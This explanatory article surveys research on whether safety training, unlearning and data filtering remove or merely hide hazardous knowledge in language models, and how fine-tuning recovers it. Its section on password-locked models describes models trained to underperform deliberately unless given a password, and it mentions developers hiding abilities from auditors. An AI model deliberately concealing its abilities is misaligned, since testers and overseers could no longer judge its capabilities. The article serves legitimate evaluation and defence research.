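# How far a little expertise unlocks hidden dangerous knowledge in AI models

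## What is hidden knowledge in an AI model, and who might use it?

Hidden knowledge in an AI model is information that the model holds but does not normally reveal in its answers. It matters most for large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, which learn from enormous amounts of text. Some of what they learn could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. Developers train their models to withhold that help, or try to remove the knowledge. How well these measures protect people depends on what the model has learned, what it reveals in its answers, and what a particular person can do with them.

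An experiment with ordinary medical questions shows how much a model's knowledge can exceed what its users get from it. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, asked 1,298 British adults to read a medical scenario, name the conditions that might explain it and decide what to do. Three chat models from 2024, working alone with the complete scenario, named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. In conversation with participants, the same models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of cases, partly because participants left out important details. The participants then wrote down a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases. A control group, most of whom used a search engine or their own knowledge, did better. This gap may be smaller with newer models, but a model's score when tested alone is still poor evidence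 of what its users can achieve.

### How a model acquires knowledge, and how developers restrict it

A language model is a network of simple processing units joined by connections of different strengths, called weights. A large model has billions of them. During pretraining, the first and most expensive stage, the developer feeds the model a vast collection of text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the model predicts the text badly. This process stores each fact as many small adjustments, so nobody can find and delete a fact like a file. Saying that a model "knows" something means that its weights hold enough information to produce the right answer, or at least to tell it from a wrong one.

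After pretraining, the developer shapes the model's behaviour in a stage called post-training. This stage includes refusal training, in which the developer rewards the model for declining harmful requests and answering harmless ones, until it is likely to decline the harmful ones. Refusal training does not target the underlying facts, so it is the clearest example of suppression, meaning training that stops a model from showing knowledge without erasing it.

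Unlearning, a more ambitious approach, trains a finished model further so that it loses one subject and keeps the others. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method that pushes the model's internal response to hazardous text towards that of a novice while trying to keep its response to ordinary text unchanged. The treated model also lost much of its knowledge of introductory virology and computer security. It takes experiments to tell whether such training erases knowledge or only suppresses it, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, warns that current unlearning algorithms can be fragile.

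Data filtering happens before any of this. The developer leaves text on the dangerous subject out of the training material so that the model never learns it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models from scratch this way because they expected attackers to find it much harder to draw out knowledge that was never there. However, filtering cannot repair an existing model. A filter will also miss some dangerous text and discard some useful text, and whether a document is harmful often depends on context. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that filtering seems to work better on broad fields of knowledge than on narrow behaviours.

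Knowledge can also stay hidden when nobody has tried to hide it. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) tested three small open models on about 1,700 harmless factual questions, such as who wrote a certain book. It measured knowledge by pairing right answers with wrong ones and calculating how often a scoring method ranked the right one higher. Some scores used only the probabilities that the model assigns to its words, which anyone running the model can observe. Others came from a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activity. The classifier's scores showed more knowledge in all three models, by 40% on average, ranging from 14% in one model to 57% in another. For 9% of the questions, the classifier ranked the correct answer above every wrong one, even though the model never produced that answer in 1,000 attempts.

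To get that last result, the researchers added the correct answer, which they already had, to the list for scoring. Someone without the answer would have gained nothing from knowing that the model could recognise it. Hidden knowledge becomes a practical risk only when a person can turn it into usable answers.

Privacy researchers use the related term "residual knowledge". *The Unseen Threat* (Hsu, Niroula and colleagues, 2026) studied image classifiers, programs that sort pictures into categories, after unlearning had supposedly removed the influence of certain pictures. It compared each one with a model retrained without those pictures. The unlearned model sometimes still classified slightly altered versions of the deleted pictures correctly when the retrained model failed. For language models and dangerous subjects, the term more broadly means knowledge that stays in the weights although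 the model's normal behaviour does not show it.

### Bringing knowledge out, and who controls the weights

Elicitation means getting a model to show its full ability. It is a routine part of honest testing, because a badly worded question can make a capable model look ignorant. In few-shot prompting, a common form of elicitation, the user puts a few worked examples in the prompt, such as three dates rewritten in a preferred format, and then gives a fourth date to convert. The model follows the pattern for the rest of that conversation, and its weights do not change.

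Fine-tuning changes a model's weights by training the finished model further on a smaller set of data. It has many ordinary uses, such as adapting a general model to radiology for a hospital or to a law firm's drafting style. Fine-tuning can teach a model something new or bring back something that earlier training had suppressed, and a higher test score alone is not enough to tell which happened. Researchers call the return of suppressed knowledge recovery, and measure it as the share of lost test performance that the model regains. If unlearning lowers a score from 65% to 25% and later training raises it to 55%, the model has regained 30 of the 40 lost points, a recovery of 75%.

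Whether an outsider can alter a model freely depends on who holds the weights. When a company keeps them on its own machines, customers send requests over the internet, and the company can watch for misuse, block answers, fix a fault for everybody at once or close an account. Anyone can download and alter the weights of an open-weight model. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, treats publication as the point where the developer loses control, because people can then copy the model, retrain it and run it in private, and nobody can recall it. Open weights also let universities and small firms study and adapt systems they could not afford to build.

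For this reason, many assessments focus on marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond what existing models and other sources already allow. This comparison is reasonable, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that small increases in risk from successive releases can add up to a large one.

### What a person brings to the model

A difficult task requires facts, judgement and practical skill, and a person who asks a model for help already has some of what it requires. Facts can be written down. Judgement is the ability to ask a precise question, notice a wrong answer and see which of several suggestions deserves attention. Practical skill is the ability to carry out the work. Much of it is tacit knowledge, such as how to swim, which people learn by doing and find hard to convey in text.

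A model can supply facts directly. It can also supply some judgement by prompting the user for missing details or checking a plan, although the user still has to decide when to believe it. Practical skill is harder to teach through a screen, at least for work that involves hands and materials. Computer intrusion is different because the work is done on a computer, and an AI agent (a model connected to software tools) can do some of it.

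These distinctions give three kinds of attacker, whom the table defines by what each lacks.

| | Facts | Judgement | Practical skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | Lacks most of them, including the vocabulary for finding them | Cannot reliably tell a good answer from a plausible wrong one | Lacks it |
| Partially informed attacker | Has the basics but lacks important parts | Can ask specific questions and catch some errors, but not all | Has some, perhaps from a neighbouring field, but not enough for the whole task |
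| Expert | Lacks little within the field | Lacks little within the field | Lacks little beyond time, or breadth outside the speciality |

Hidden knowledge matters most for the partially informed attacker, who has some relevant training or information but could not carry out the whole attack unaided. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which concerns chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, argues for setting aside both extremes because people with no technical background cannot act on a model's instructions, and people with medium or high skill could plan or carry out an attack without them. Including the skilled group would confuse what they already knew with what the AI added. The argument is sound as far as it goes, but it treats beginners' ability as fixed, and a model that teaches patiently might change that.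 Its upper limit also excludes some people who have considerable training but still lack one essential part of what they need.

Partly trained people plausibly gain more than beginners do. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) suggests that users with basic university training in biology may ask more precise questions and evaluate the answers better, and that specialists mainly gain speed, breadth and help with troubleshooting.

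A harmless trial shows how partial training can help people use a model, and where it falls short. Roemer, Schlicker and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, gave 68 medical students three written cases on diseases of the joints and immune system. Students with a chat model chose the correct diagnosis 77.5% of the time, against 32.4% for students who had only websites and other ordinary references. But the researchers had given the students a prepared prompt and told them to enter the whole case, so the students didn't have to work out what to ask. They did have to spot the model's errors themselves, and many failed. In one case, 73.5% of the AI group had the right diagnosis before they consulted the model. The model usually suggested a wrong one, and afterwards only 52.9% were right. Two students who had the correct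 answer questioned the model about the age limit for the disease it proposed, and kept their own diagnosis.

The trial by Bean and colleagues, which tested the general public, used different cases and different instructions from this one. The prepared prompt may therefore explain as much of the difference between the students and the public as medical education does.

Expertise is also only part of what makes an attacker dangerous. Zhang lists prior knowledge of the field as one of six attributes, alongside technical sophistication, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. A group can pool its members' skills. Developers write their safety policies with quite different users in mind, and Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) found in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* that the policies' danger thresholds differ substantially in scope and precision.

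### Uplift

Uplift is how much better people do with AI than with a stated alternative, usually the internet alone. Researchers calculate it in two ways:

- **As a ratio:** success rate with AI ÷ success rate without AI
- **As a difference:** success rate with AI − success rate without AI

In a hypothetical class on repairing bicycle gears, 10% of complete beginners succeed with the internet alone and 30% succeed when they also have an AI model, a ratio of 3 and a difference of 20 percentage points. Among people who have already fixed a few bicycles, the rates are 50% and 80%, a ratio of 1.6 and a difference of 30 points. Beginners therefore gained more when uplift is measured as a ratio, while the more experienced group gained more when it is measured as a difference. Neither measure shows that 80% of the more experienced group can now do the repair, which also matters for assessing risk.

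Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, prefer the ratio of success with AI to success without it because it allows comparison between tasks with different scales. When nobody succeeds without AI, the denominator is zero and the ratio becomes infinite. They would treat that as a warning that the model has made an impossible task possible. This is sensible for a large, well-run study, but in a small one a single lucky success with AI could trigger the warning, so studies should always report the raw numbers with the ratio.

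They also recommend testing the model alone to see whether the person contributes anything. In the rheumatology trial, the model alone chose correctly 71.6% of the time, so it could have achieved most of the students' success with AI without them.

The choice of alternative can change the result as much as the choice of formula. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological risk, notes that search engines now include AI and that members of a control group may consult a chatbot at home after hours. Either would make the two groups more alike and the measured uplift too small. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) therefore asks researchers to name the AI system, the outcome, the people and the comparison each time. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues for measuring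 success at several points along a task, which can capture progress that a single pass-or-fail result would miss, such as when someone gets further with AI but still does not finish.

### Why researchers test stand-ins for dangerous knowledge

Researchers can't ethically ask volunteers to build a weapon, and a public exam on how to build one would teach people to do it. They therefore give people safe tasks that require similar abilities, and test models with proxy benchmarks, which cover harmless knowledge that tends to accompany dangerous knowledge.

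The best-known test is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, or WMDP, which Li and colleagues published in 2024. It consists of several thousand multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and computer security. Each has four options, so random guessing would score about 25%. Specialists wrote questions about knowledge that leads towards dangerous knowledge, is closely related to it or is one component of it. At least two experts from different organisations checked every question, and the team removed anything that reviewers considered sensitive.

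Li and colleagues removed 122 sensitive biology questions from the public WMDP set and tested two models on them before and after unlearning. Both times, accuracy on these private questions was close to accuracy on the public ones. This supports using WMDP as a proxy for more hazardous facts in biology, though the test covered only two models and one unlearning method.

WMDP tests a model's factual knowledge. It does not test whether the model can guide a confused user through a long task, or measure the user's judgement or practical skill. According to the WMDP paper, a high score therefore does not prove that a model is dangerous, because the model may be unable to combine what it knows into a working sequence of steps. But the paper takes a low score to suggest that the model lacks the knowledge it would need to help.

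The second inference holds only if the test drew out everything the model knew. David Krueger, a professor of machine learning whom Zhang quotes, told Canadian legislators that current tests can reveal danger in an AI system but "cannot show that it is safe". A model that was never trained on the dangerous material and a model trained to conceal it can both score 25%, and the only way to tell them apart is to try to recover the knowledge.

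## Does safety training remove dangerous knowledge or only hide it?

In most published tests, training a language model to forget a subject has hidden much of the knowledge without erasing it. Researchers test for this by training the model further and checking what knowledge returns. A higher score may also come from new learning or from practice with the test, so the decisive comparison is with a model that never learned the material.

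### Comparison with a model that never learned

Researchers give the same further training to a model that supposedly forgot the dangerous knowledge and a model that was never taught it, then ask both the same questions. If the first model improves faster or further, some of its old knowledge survived. Suppose both start at 40%, and afterwards the first model scores 80% and the second 45%. The extra training accounts for about 5 points of the first model's 40-point rise, and the other 35 are evidence of surviving knowledge.

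The two models have to differ only in whether they were ever trained on the removed material. A model that has had one novel removed, but was also trained on the author's other books, may relearn the plot quickly even if nothing of the plot survived. If it were compared with a model trained on none of the author's books, its faster relearning would make it seem that some of the plot had remained. The best reference is therefore a copy trained from scratch on everything except the removed material.

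*From Dormant to Deleted* (Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues, 2025) made this comparison with image classifiers, which are small enough to retrain from scratch. The main classifiers learned from 50,000 pictures in ten categories. The researchers used a range of unlearning methods to make a classifier forget 500 unusual pictures, all of aeroplanes in one version, and trained a fresh classifier without them. Both classifiers then recognised about half of the 500. The researchers next trained both further, again without the 500. Under several of the methods, the classifier that had been made to forget the pictures rose from around 50% accuracy on them to nearly 100%, while the fresh classifier stayed at 50%.

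Only unusual pictures, which a classifier has to memorise, can show whether the memory survived. An ordinary photograph of an aeroplane looks like thousands of others, so a classifier that never saw it will recognise it anyway, and the two models behave alike. The contrast was sharper when the researchers spread the 500 unusual pictures over all ten categories. The never-taught classifier's accuracy stayed very low, while many of the others again came close to 100%. Some unlearning methods did resist, so the failure is common but not universal.

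Residue can also appear without any further training. Hsu and colleagues tested slightly altered pictures and found residue in more than 7% of the forgotten ones. They also proved, under certain mathematical assumptions, that an unlearned model and a retrained one will sometimes disagree about slightly altered inputs, even when the two are formally guaranteed to be statistically close.

The logic of the comparison applies to language models, but the jump from 50% to nearly 100% does not. Nobody can afford to retrain a large language model from scratch for every subject it should forget. Even with unlimited money, developers would struggle to decide what to leave out because, as Siddiqui and colleagues point out, no clear line separates the knowledge needed for a biological weapon from the rest of biology. A language model can also infer facts that were in none of its training documents, so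 a correct answer need not mean that unlearning failed. Its score can depend on how the question is worded, whereas a classifier's answer is simply right or wrong. Defences do not transfer reliably either, since one that had worked on language models gave the image classifiers no extra protection.

Researchers can still run the comparison on a small scale, using invented facts that they add to a language model. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) used biographies of fictional authors. After several common unlearning methods, further training quickly brought the biographies back. Models treated with the paper's own method resisted this better, but not as well as a model that had never been trained on the biographies.

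The further training can be unrelated to the forgotten subject. According to *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026), unlearned language models tend to regain forgotten content when trained on harmless material, whereas a model retrained without that content ideally would not. A company that adapts a model for ordinary business could therefore unknowingly undo a protection.

### Abilities that researchers hid on purpose

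Researchers can be certain that a model has a hidden ability if they hid it themselves. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, trained models to perform well only when the prompt contained a password, and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. They then tried to restore the ability without the password. The tasks, all harmless, were writing code, solving mathematics problems, explaining errors in code and answering a multiple-choice exam.

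The study distinguishes between exhibiting an ability and possessing it. A model exhibits an ability if it gives good answers to typical questions. It possesses the ability if some reasonable prompt would produce good answers, where "reasonable" means the prompt doesn't supply the ability itself. For example, a reasonable prompt could ask the model to translate like a professional, but it couldn't include a French–English dictionary. Under this definition, it is hard to prove that a model lacks an ability, because a prompt nobody has tried might still work.

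Fine-tuning on good demonstrations restored most of the hidden performance in most of the tasks. A single demonstration was often enough when the answers were long. The multiple-choice exam required a few hundred, perhaps because a one-letter answer contains much less information than a full solution. Restoring performance in one subject usually restored it in others, even when the researchers had locked each subject with a different password.

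The researchers had trained the model to keep answering exam questions badly even when its prompt contained a correctly answered example. A tester who relied on such few-shot prompting would have concluded that the model lacked the knowledge, but fine-tuning showed that the model had it.

How much of the hidden ability returned depended on what the person restoring it could provide. Locked models trained on a weaker model's error-filled demonstrations did better than the weaker model but often stayed well below their true ability. Greenblatt and colleagues also tried rewarding correct answers without showing any. This often worked for code but did poorly for mathematics, where the locked model's first attempts were so bad that there was little to reward. A safety tester without access to experts may therefore underestimate a model. An attacker's own knowledge may likewise limit what he can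 recover, although the study did not test people.

Password-locked models are an imperfect stand-in for models whose knowledge is hidden for other reasons. They follow a simple rule, and the researchers had first trained them to be good at the task, which may have made the ability easier to recover. In a small artificial model that learned to hide its ability from the start of training, recovery took two to four times as much data. The study also did not cover a developer who hides an ability from auditors and trains the model to resist recovery.

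### Facts that unlearning was supposed to remove

A locked model was never meant to lose anything, so it cannot show what happens when a developer tries to erase knowledge. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, tested that directly, starting from a strict definition of removal. The World Health Organization dates from 1948. Imagine another world in which it dates from 1949, and a model that learned the date there. If unlearning really removes the fact, nobody who inspects the two models' weights afterwards should be able to tell which world each came from. In symbols,

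I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where Y is the correct answer, θ the original weights and U(θ) the weights after unlearning. I stands for mutual information, the amount that knowing one thing reveals about another.

Nobody can calculate this for a large model, so Deeb and Roger estimated it. They collected facts that give no help in guessing one another, such as the years of major events in the twentieth century, and applied unlearning to all of them. They then retrained the model on some of the facts and tested it on the others. This addresses the concern that retraining might simply reteach the tested facts, because a model that has truly lost the year of one event cannot work it out from the years of others.

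The researchers tried three unlearning methods on dates, general exam questions and a cleaned version of WMDP, all covering things the model had learned in pretraining. Whenever the model stayed useful for other purposes, it regained at least 88% of its original accuracy. Even when they pushed one method so far that accuracy on unrelated material fell to 25%, the model recovered the forgotten dates. A model that another team had trained to resist fine-tuning also regained accuracy.

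The 88% is the unlearned model's accuracy divided by the original model's after both have had the same further training, not the share of lost points regained. Suppose the original model scores 60%. A ratio of 88% then means the unlearned model scores 52.8%. If unlearning had lowered its score to 30%, it has regained 22.8 of the 30 lost points, or 76%. The ratio also counts correct guesses, so a model that scored 25% by guessing at random would still have a ratio of 42%.

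Deeb and Roger also hid knowledge deliberately. They trained a model on invented birthdays until it got 98% of them right. They then trained a different part of the network to conceal some birthdays while still giving others. Accuracy on the concealed birthdays fell to 35%, and further training quickly brought it back to 83%.

In one experiment, however, two of the three unlearning methods came close to real removal, judged against a model that had never seen the information. The researchers added invented birthdays by fine-tuning and then applied ordinary unlearning. Those two methods left a ratio below 35%. Since no model can score above 100%, the unlearned models were getting fewer than 35% of the answers right. A model that had never seen the birthdays reached at most 31.2% after the same training.

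Deeb and Roger suspect that facts learned in fine-tuning are stored shallowly, which makes them easier to remove than facts learned in pretraining. They had only one set of fine-tuned facts, so this explanation is uncertain. If it is right, it weakens many later studies, including the one that used facts about fictional authors, because methods that look successful on recently added facts may do worse on the biology or computer security a model learned in pretraining.

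The test has two limits. Safety training might hide each fact separately, so that restoring some facts doesn't restore the others. The model would then pass the test while still having all the knowledge. The test also works only for isolated facts. Nobody can divide a skill such as programming into parts that don't help with one another, and much of the knowledge that would make a model dangerous is more like a skill than a set of isolated facts.

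### Why the knowledge comes back

To find the cause, Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Erase or Hide?*, measured how strongly each unit in a network pushed the model towards or away from a particular answer, before and after unlearning. Real erasure should weaken the units that push towards the answer. In most cases, those units kept much of their influence, and the larger change was that other units began to push against the answer. The researchers call these other units "spurious unlearning neurons". The knowledge remains in the model, and further training can remove the suppression.

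Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, offer a different account. As a model reads, each layer produces a long list of numbers. Over many texts, these lists vary mainly along a few shared patterns, called dominant components, and a large number of minor components account for the rest. The researchers found that unlearning changes mostly the dominant components and that further training readily reverses those changes, often by more than 90%. Their theory gives the share reversed in component k as approximately

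1 − e^(−c·σₖ²·T)

where σₖ² is how much the component varies, T is the amount of further training and c is a constant. For a component where c·σₖ²·T equals 3, the formula gives 95%. For one that varies a hundredth as much, it gives 3%. Unlearning that acts on minor components should therefore last longer.

The best predictor of whether the image classifiers would recognize forgotten pictures again was how far unlearning had moved their weights. Siddiqui and colleagues measured this as the straight-line distance between the weights before and after unlearning. The classifiers generally recognized the pictures again after unlearning with the methods that moved the weights least.

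These accounts are compatible, since each describes a change that leaves most of the original structure in place. But the evidence for them comes from rather different settings: facts about celebrities in two small language models, test questions in a somewhat larger one, and pictures. The best support is that defences built on each idea improve resistance, though not always by much. When Xiao and colleagues added their remedy alone to the unlearning method that Li and colleagues published with WMDP, accuracy on the computer-security questions after further training fell only from 54.6% to 53.9%. Resistance improved much more when they combined the remedy with other changes.

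### What newer defences achieve

One of those changes, from Sondej and Yang's (2025) *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, keeps each unlearning step away from the patterns that many texts share. The table gives Xiao and colleagues' results on the computer-security part of WMDP, where the original model scored 57.6%. Like Deeb and Roger, they measured accuracy on questions left out of the further training. The last column gives the recovery, calculated from their scores.

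| Unlearning method | General exam score (65.1% originally) | After unlearning | After further training | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues' method | 52.8% | 28.7% | 54.6% | 90% |
| The same, with Sondej and Yang's technique | 64.1% | 28.0% | 50.5% | 76% |
| A method that alters the output of certain layers, with Sondej and Yang's technique | 65.0% | 20.2% | 37.2% | 45% |
| The same, with Xiao and colleagues' technique added | 64.7% | 25.9% | 31.6% | 18% |

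A fall from 90% to 18% is a real advance, and the general exam score barely dropped. But among the image classifiers, the most resistant methods were the least accurate on ordinary pictures. A general exam may miss some of the useful knowledge a language model loses, since the model can forget material closely related to the forbidden subject and still do well in history or law.

Results on biology also show that a low score straight after unlearning can be misleading. Li and colleagues' method lowered accuracy on biology questions from 64.0% to 26.7%, close to random guessing, but further training raised it to 49.8%, recovering 62% of the lost accuracy. Tian and Zhou (2026), in *A Robust Unlearning Method with Adaptive Knowledge Guidance and Memory Preservation*, found similar weaknesses in earlier methods on the biology part of WMDP. Their own method, which strengthens the parts of the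 network most involved in the forbidden subject, held up better than the methods they compared it with. But they did not include a model that had never been taught the subject, so their figures cannot show how much of the knowledge returned and how much the further training supplied.

Yang and colleagues' defence stops the opposing units from forming. One of their models originally answered 92% of the questions about celebrities correctly, and every unlearning method reduced this to zero. After further training on some of the forgotten facts, accuracy on the rest rose to between 18% and 76% with the existing methods, depending on the method and the amount of training, and to about 15% with the new defence. In a second model, it rose to between 23% and 67% with the existing methods and between 5% and 29% with the new defence. After harmless further training, the difference in the first model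 was smaller, with accuracy rising to 14% with the best existing method and 13% with the new defence.

Results from later in 2026 are mixed. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) compared a new defence with an older one, using news articles. After further training, the new defence left 61% less word-for-word memory of the articles than the older one, but only 19% less knowledge of what they reported. The smaller figure matters more for misuse, because someone seeking help needs the content, not the original wording. *BLADE* (2026) introduced a method that scored 0.97 out of 1 on a combined measure of forgetting and usefulness, while the next best method scored 0.83. The paper also reports that the method works less well when someone retrains the model on the forgotten material.

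All these figures depend on the recovery attempts each team made. A more determined attempt could recover more, so they are best read as minimum estimates of what remains. The developer of an open-weight model cannot limit what others try, so relying on unlearning as the only protection would be unwise.

### How far to trust the scores

Most of this evidence consists of multiple-choice scores, and some of WMDP's questions can be answered from the options alone. *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024) reports that the longest option is correct in 42% of the biology questions, compared with the 25% expected by chance. Options such as "All of the above" are also usually correct. The researchers gave a small model each question with its four options in all 24 possible orders. It answered 172 questions correctly in every order, and it still did so for 39 of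 those when the researchers removed the question.

This flaw can make a model seem to have recovered knowledge it still lacks. Suppose a model scores 64% before unlearning and 25% afterward, because the disruption leaves it guessing at random. Further training then teaches it to pick the longest option, which raises its score to 42%. It has regained 17 of the 39 lost points, so it appears to have recovered 44% of what it lost without remembering any biology. Comparing it with a model that was never taught the biology would reveal the error, because that model would learn the same trick from the same training.

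O'Brien and colleagues had three models answer without seeing the questions, then removed the items the models could guess. The remaining 868 biology questions test knowledge better. Sondej and Yang looked for similar guessing in computer security. The longest option was correct on 52% of the 21 questions where accuracy rose after further training, and on 14% of the other 7. This fits the idea that some of the recovery was guesswork, but the comparison is weak because 14% of 7 is a single question.

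Results on multiple-choice questions also depend on how researchers read the model's answer. They can check which letter, from A to D, the model considers most probable, or do the same with the full wording of each option. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) tried both. After further training, the model regained its original performance when the researchers scored letters, but showed no similar recovery when they scored the wording. Researchers can't tell from the scores alone whether the training mostly restored the model's ability to handle the exam format, or whether the knowledge was there and only scoring the letters revealed it.

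A more direct check is to have the model explain its answers. A small analysis did this with two models that had regained part of their scores after unlearning on biology, using questions on which their answers had changed. The explanation supported the correct answer in 40% of cases for one model and 47% for the other. In the rest, the model chose the right letter without a supporting reason, contradicted itself or wrote something incoherent. But even on questions that the models had answered correctly all along, only 60% to 63% of the explanations passed, so much of the incoherence came from damage that unlearning had done to the models.

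Suppose a model scores 60% before suppression, 30% after it and 55% after further training. It has regained 25 of the 30 lost points, or 83%. If only 40% to 47% of the regained answers are genuine, they account for 10 to 11.75 points, and recovery falls to between 33% and 39%. This correction is rough because some of the original model's correct answers were presumably guesses too, and removing those from the 30 lost points would raise the corrected figure somewhat.

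Multiple-choice tests can also miss what matters for misuse. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* argues that WMDP's questions often resemble a science quiz more than real work, and notes that many such tests have become too easy to distinguish between the best models. In the invented case, the model's 55% is the share of four-option questions it answers correctly. A person seeking help would have no options and would have to tell the model's sound explanations from its incoherent ones.

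## Can a user supply what a model was never taught?

A user can give a model facts it never learned, and the model will often use them well. But someone has to find those facts first, and the model then contributes less than if it had already known them. Data filtering, which leaves dangerous text out of the training material, therefore protects people differently from suppression. *Deep Ignorance* is the fullest test of data filtering in biology.

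### How the researchers kept the knowledge out

O'Brien and colleagues trained several language models from scratch that differed mainly in their training data. Each had 6.9 billion weights and trained on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The first 500 billion came from a general collection of web pages, and the last 50 billion from a mixture with more high-quality and specialist material. The researchers trained one model on all the data. For the others, they first removed documents likely to teach the biology that WMDP tests.

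The filter had two stages. First, a program searched each document for specialist terms that another language model had compiled from about 24,000 scientific documents. More than 90% of documents contained so few of these terms that they went straight into the training text. A small classifier then judged whether each remaining document was actually about the hazardous subject. It could keep a leaflet telling people to cover their coughs, for example, which the word search might flag because it mentions pathogens. Running the classifier took about 0.83% of the computing power needed to train a model.

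The researchers compared two strengths of filter. The strong filter discarded every document that failed the word search, which came to 8.42% of documents in the main phase of training and 9.36% in the last phase. The weak filter did the same in the main phase, but in the last phase it used the classifier to clear almost half of the documents the word search had flagged, and so discarded only 4.96%. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports that the classifier caught 98% of hazardous documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous, so much of the discarded text was probably harmless.

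To keep the amount of training equal, the researchers trained the filtered models on some of the remaining text twice. These models did about as well as the unfiltered model on tests of general knowledge, common sense, reading comprehension, and school and college biology, but much worse on hazardous biology. When the researchers scored each possible answer separately, so that the models could not compare the options, the filtered models performed close to chance on hazardous biology. When the models were given all four options together, filtering still lowered their scores, but by less than the best suppression methods did.

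These models were weak by commercial standards. The researchers trained them only until the unfiltered version answered half of WMDP's biology questions correctly, and never trained them to hold a conversation. Filtering had a more modest effect in an experiment at the AI company Anthropic. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) removed material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the training data and trained new models on the rest. On a test of harmful capabilities, filtering reduced the models' advantage over random guessing by 33%. The two studies used different filters and tests, so their results do not show which filter was better.

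### Further training had to teach the subject

The filtered models differed most from suppressed ones when O'Brien and colleagues tried to restore the missing knowledge. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of adversarial training (rounds of adjustments to the weights) on 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times what earlier safeguards had withstood. Training on unrelated, harmless text did not raise their scores on hazardous biology, but it quickly undid the suppression methods the researchers tested for comparison. A company that adapts a filtered model for ordinary business is therefore unlikely to restore the knowledge by accident.

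An experiment with much smaller models suggests that filtering lasts longer because a filtered model has to learn the subject almost from the beginning, while a model that has unlearned it can recover knowledge it still holds. Shilov and colleagues trained models of 254 million weights on English Wikipedia, where biology articles made up 3.7% of the text, or about 137 million tokens. They then measured how much biology text a model had to be trained on before it could predict such text as well as a model trained on all of Wikipedia. After unlearning with the method that Li and colleagues published alongside WMDP, a model needed 13 million tokens. A model trained without the biology articles needed 85 million, and one trained without related fields such as medicine and chemistry needed 92 million, about two-thirds of all the biology in the original training text.

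O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps may not be enough. Anyone who can run a hundred steps of training can run thousands at little extra cost, and 300 million tokens is only about 0.05% of what their models had already read. They expect good training material to be scarcer than computing power. WMDP's questions and documents, which were deliberately safe, cost more than $200,000 to produce. Hazardous material would presumably take more expertise to assemble, but nobody has established how much, or how well a model would learn from a poor collection.

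If they are right, filtering raises the expertise an attacker needs. Restoring suppressed knowledge takes some skill with AI models, but teaching a model a missing subject also takes the ability to recognise good material on it, which a partially informed attacker may lack. With an open-weight model, however, one expert could do the teaching and pass the result to people who know much less. The difficulty of teaching the model would therefore protect against most individuals, but not against a group that includes an expert.

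The researchers also tried teaching models false biology instead of true biology. This worked no better than filtering alone, and further training on the false documents often raised a filtered model's score on the hazardous questions. They suspect that training on biology-style text made the models better at guessing. Better guessing on multiple-choice tests can also exaggerate how much knowledge a model recovers after unlearning.

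Filtering seems to work better on facts than on attitudes. When other teams filtered out toxic text, such as insults, their models were sometimes easier to push into bad behaviour than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that rudeness requires no precise information, so a model can be rude without having read much abuse. A scientific fact is precise and may appear in only a few documents, and a model trained on none of them usually cannot state it.

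### An open-book exam

A model can still answer a question about something it never learned if the answer is in the prompt. To measure this, O'Brien and colleagues had another language model write 1,000 multiple-choice questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. Each question was meant to have one answer that experts would know, and to be hard for non-experts without the abstract but trivial with it. The models being tested answered the questions twice, once without the relevant abstract and once with it in the prompt.

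The filtered models did well when given the abstracts, because filtering had removed their knowledge of the subject but not their ability to read about it. Filtered models did badly, even when given the answer, if they had also received a suppression method that disrupts a model's internal activity when the subject comes up. No defence the researchers tested worked in every condition.

This result matters for any model connected to a search engine, because a single query may retrieve the missing information. The result also has a benign use. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a company running a filtered model on its own machines could give a vetted laboratory access to a specialist database and withhold it from everyone else. The laboratory would get a useful assistant without the model having to learn the material.

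### Unlocking knowledge and replacing it

The open-book result is more or less worrying depending on what the user had to supply. Information from a user can unlock knowledge the model already has or replace knowledge it lacks.

Suppose one developer suppresses a model's knowledge of French cooking, and another trains a model without any French recipes. A user gives each model ten French recipes. The first model may then produce a hundred others that the user has never seen. The second can explain the ten, adjust them for eight guests or suggest a substitute for butter, but its knowledge of French cooking comes from the user.

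Telling the two apart requires asking about something the user did not supply, as Deeb and Roger did with their unlearned models. In the open-book exam, by contrast, every passage contained the answer to its question.

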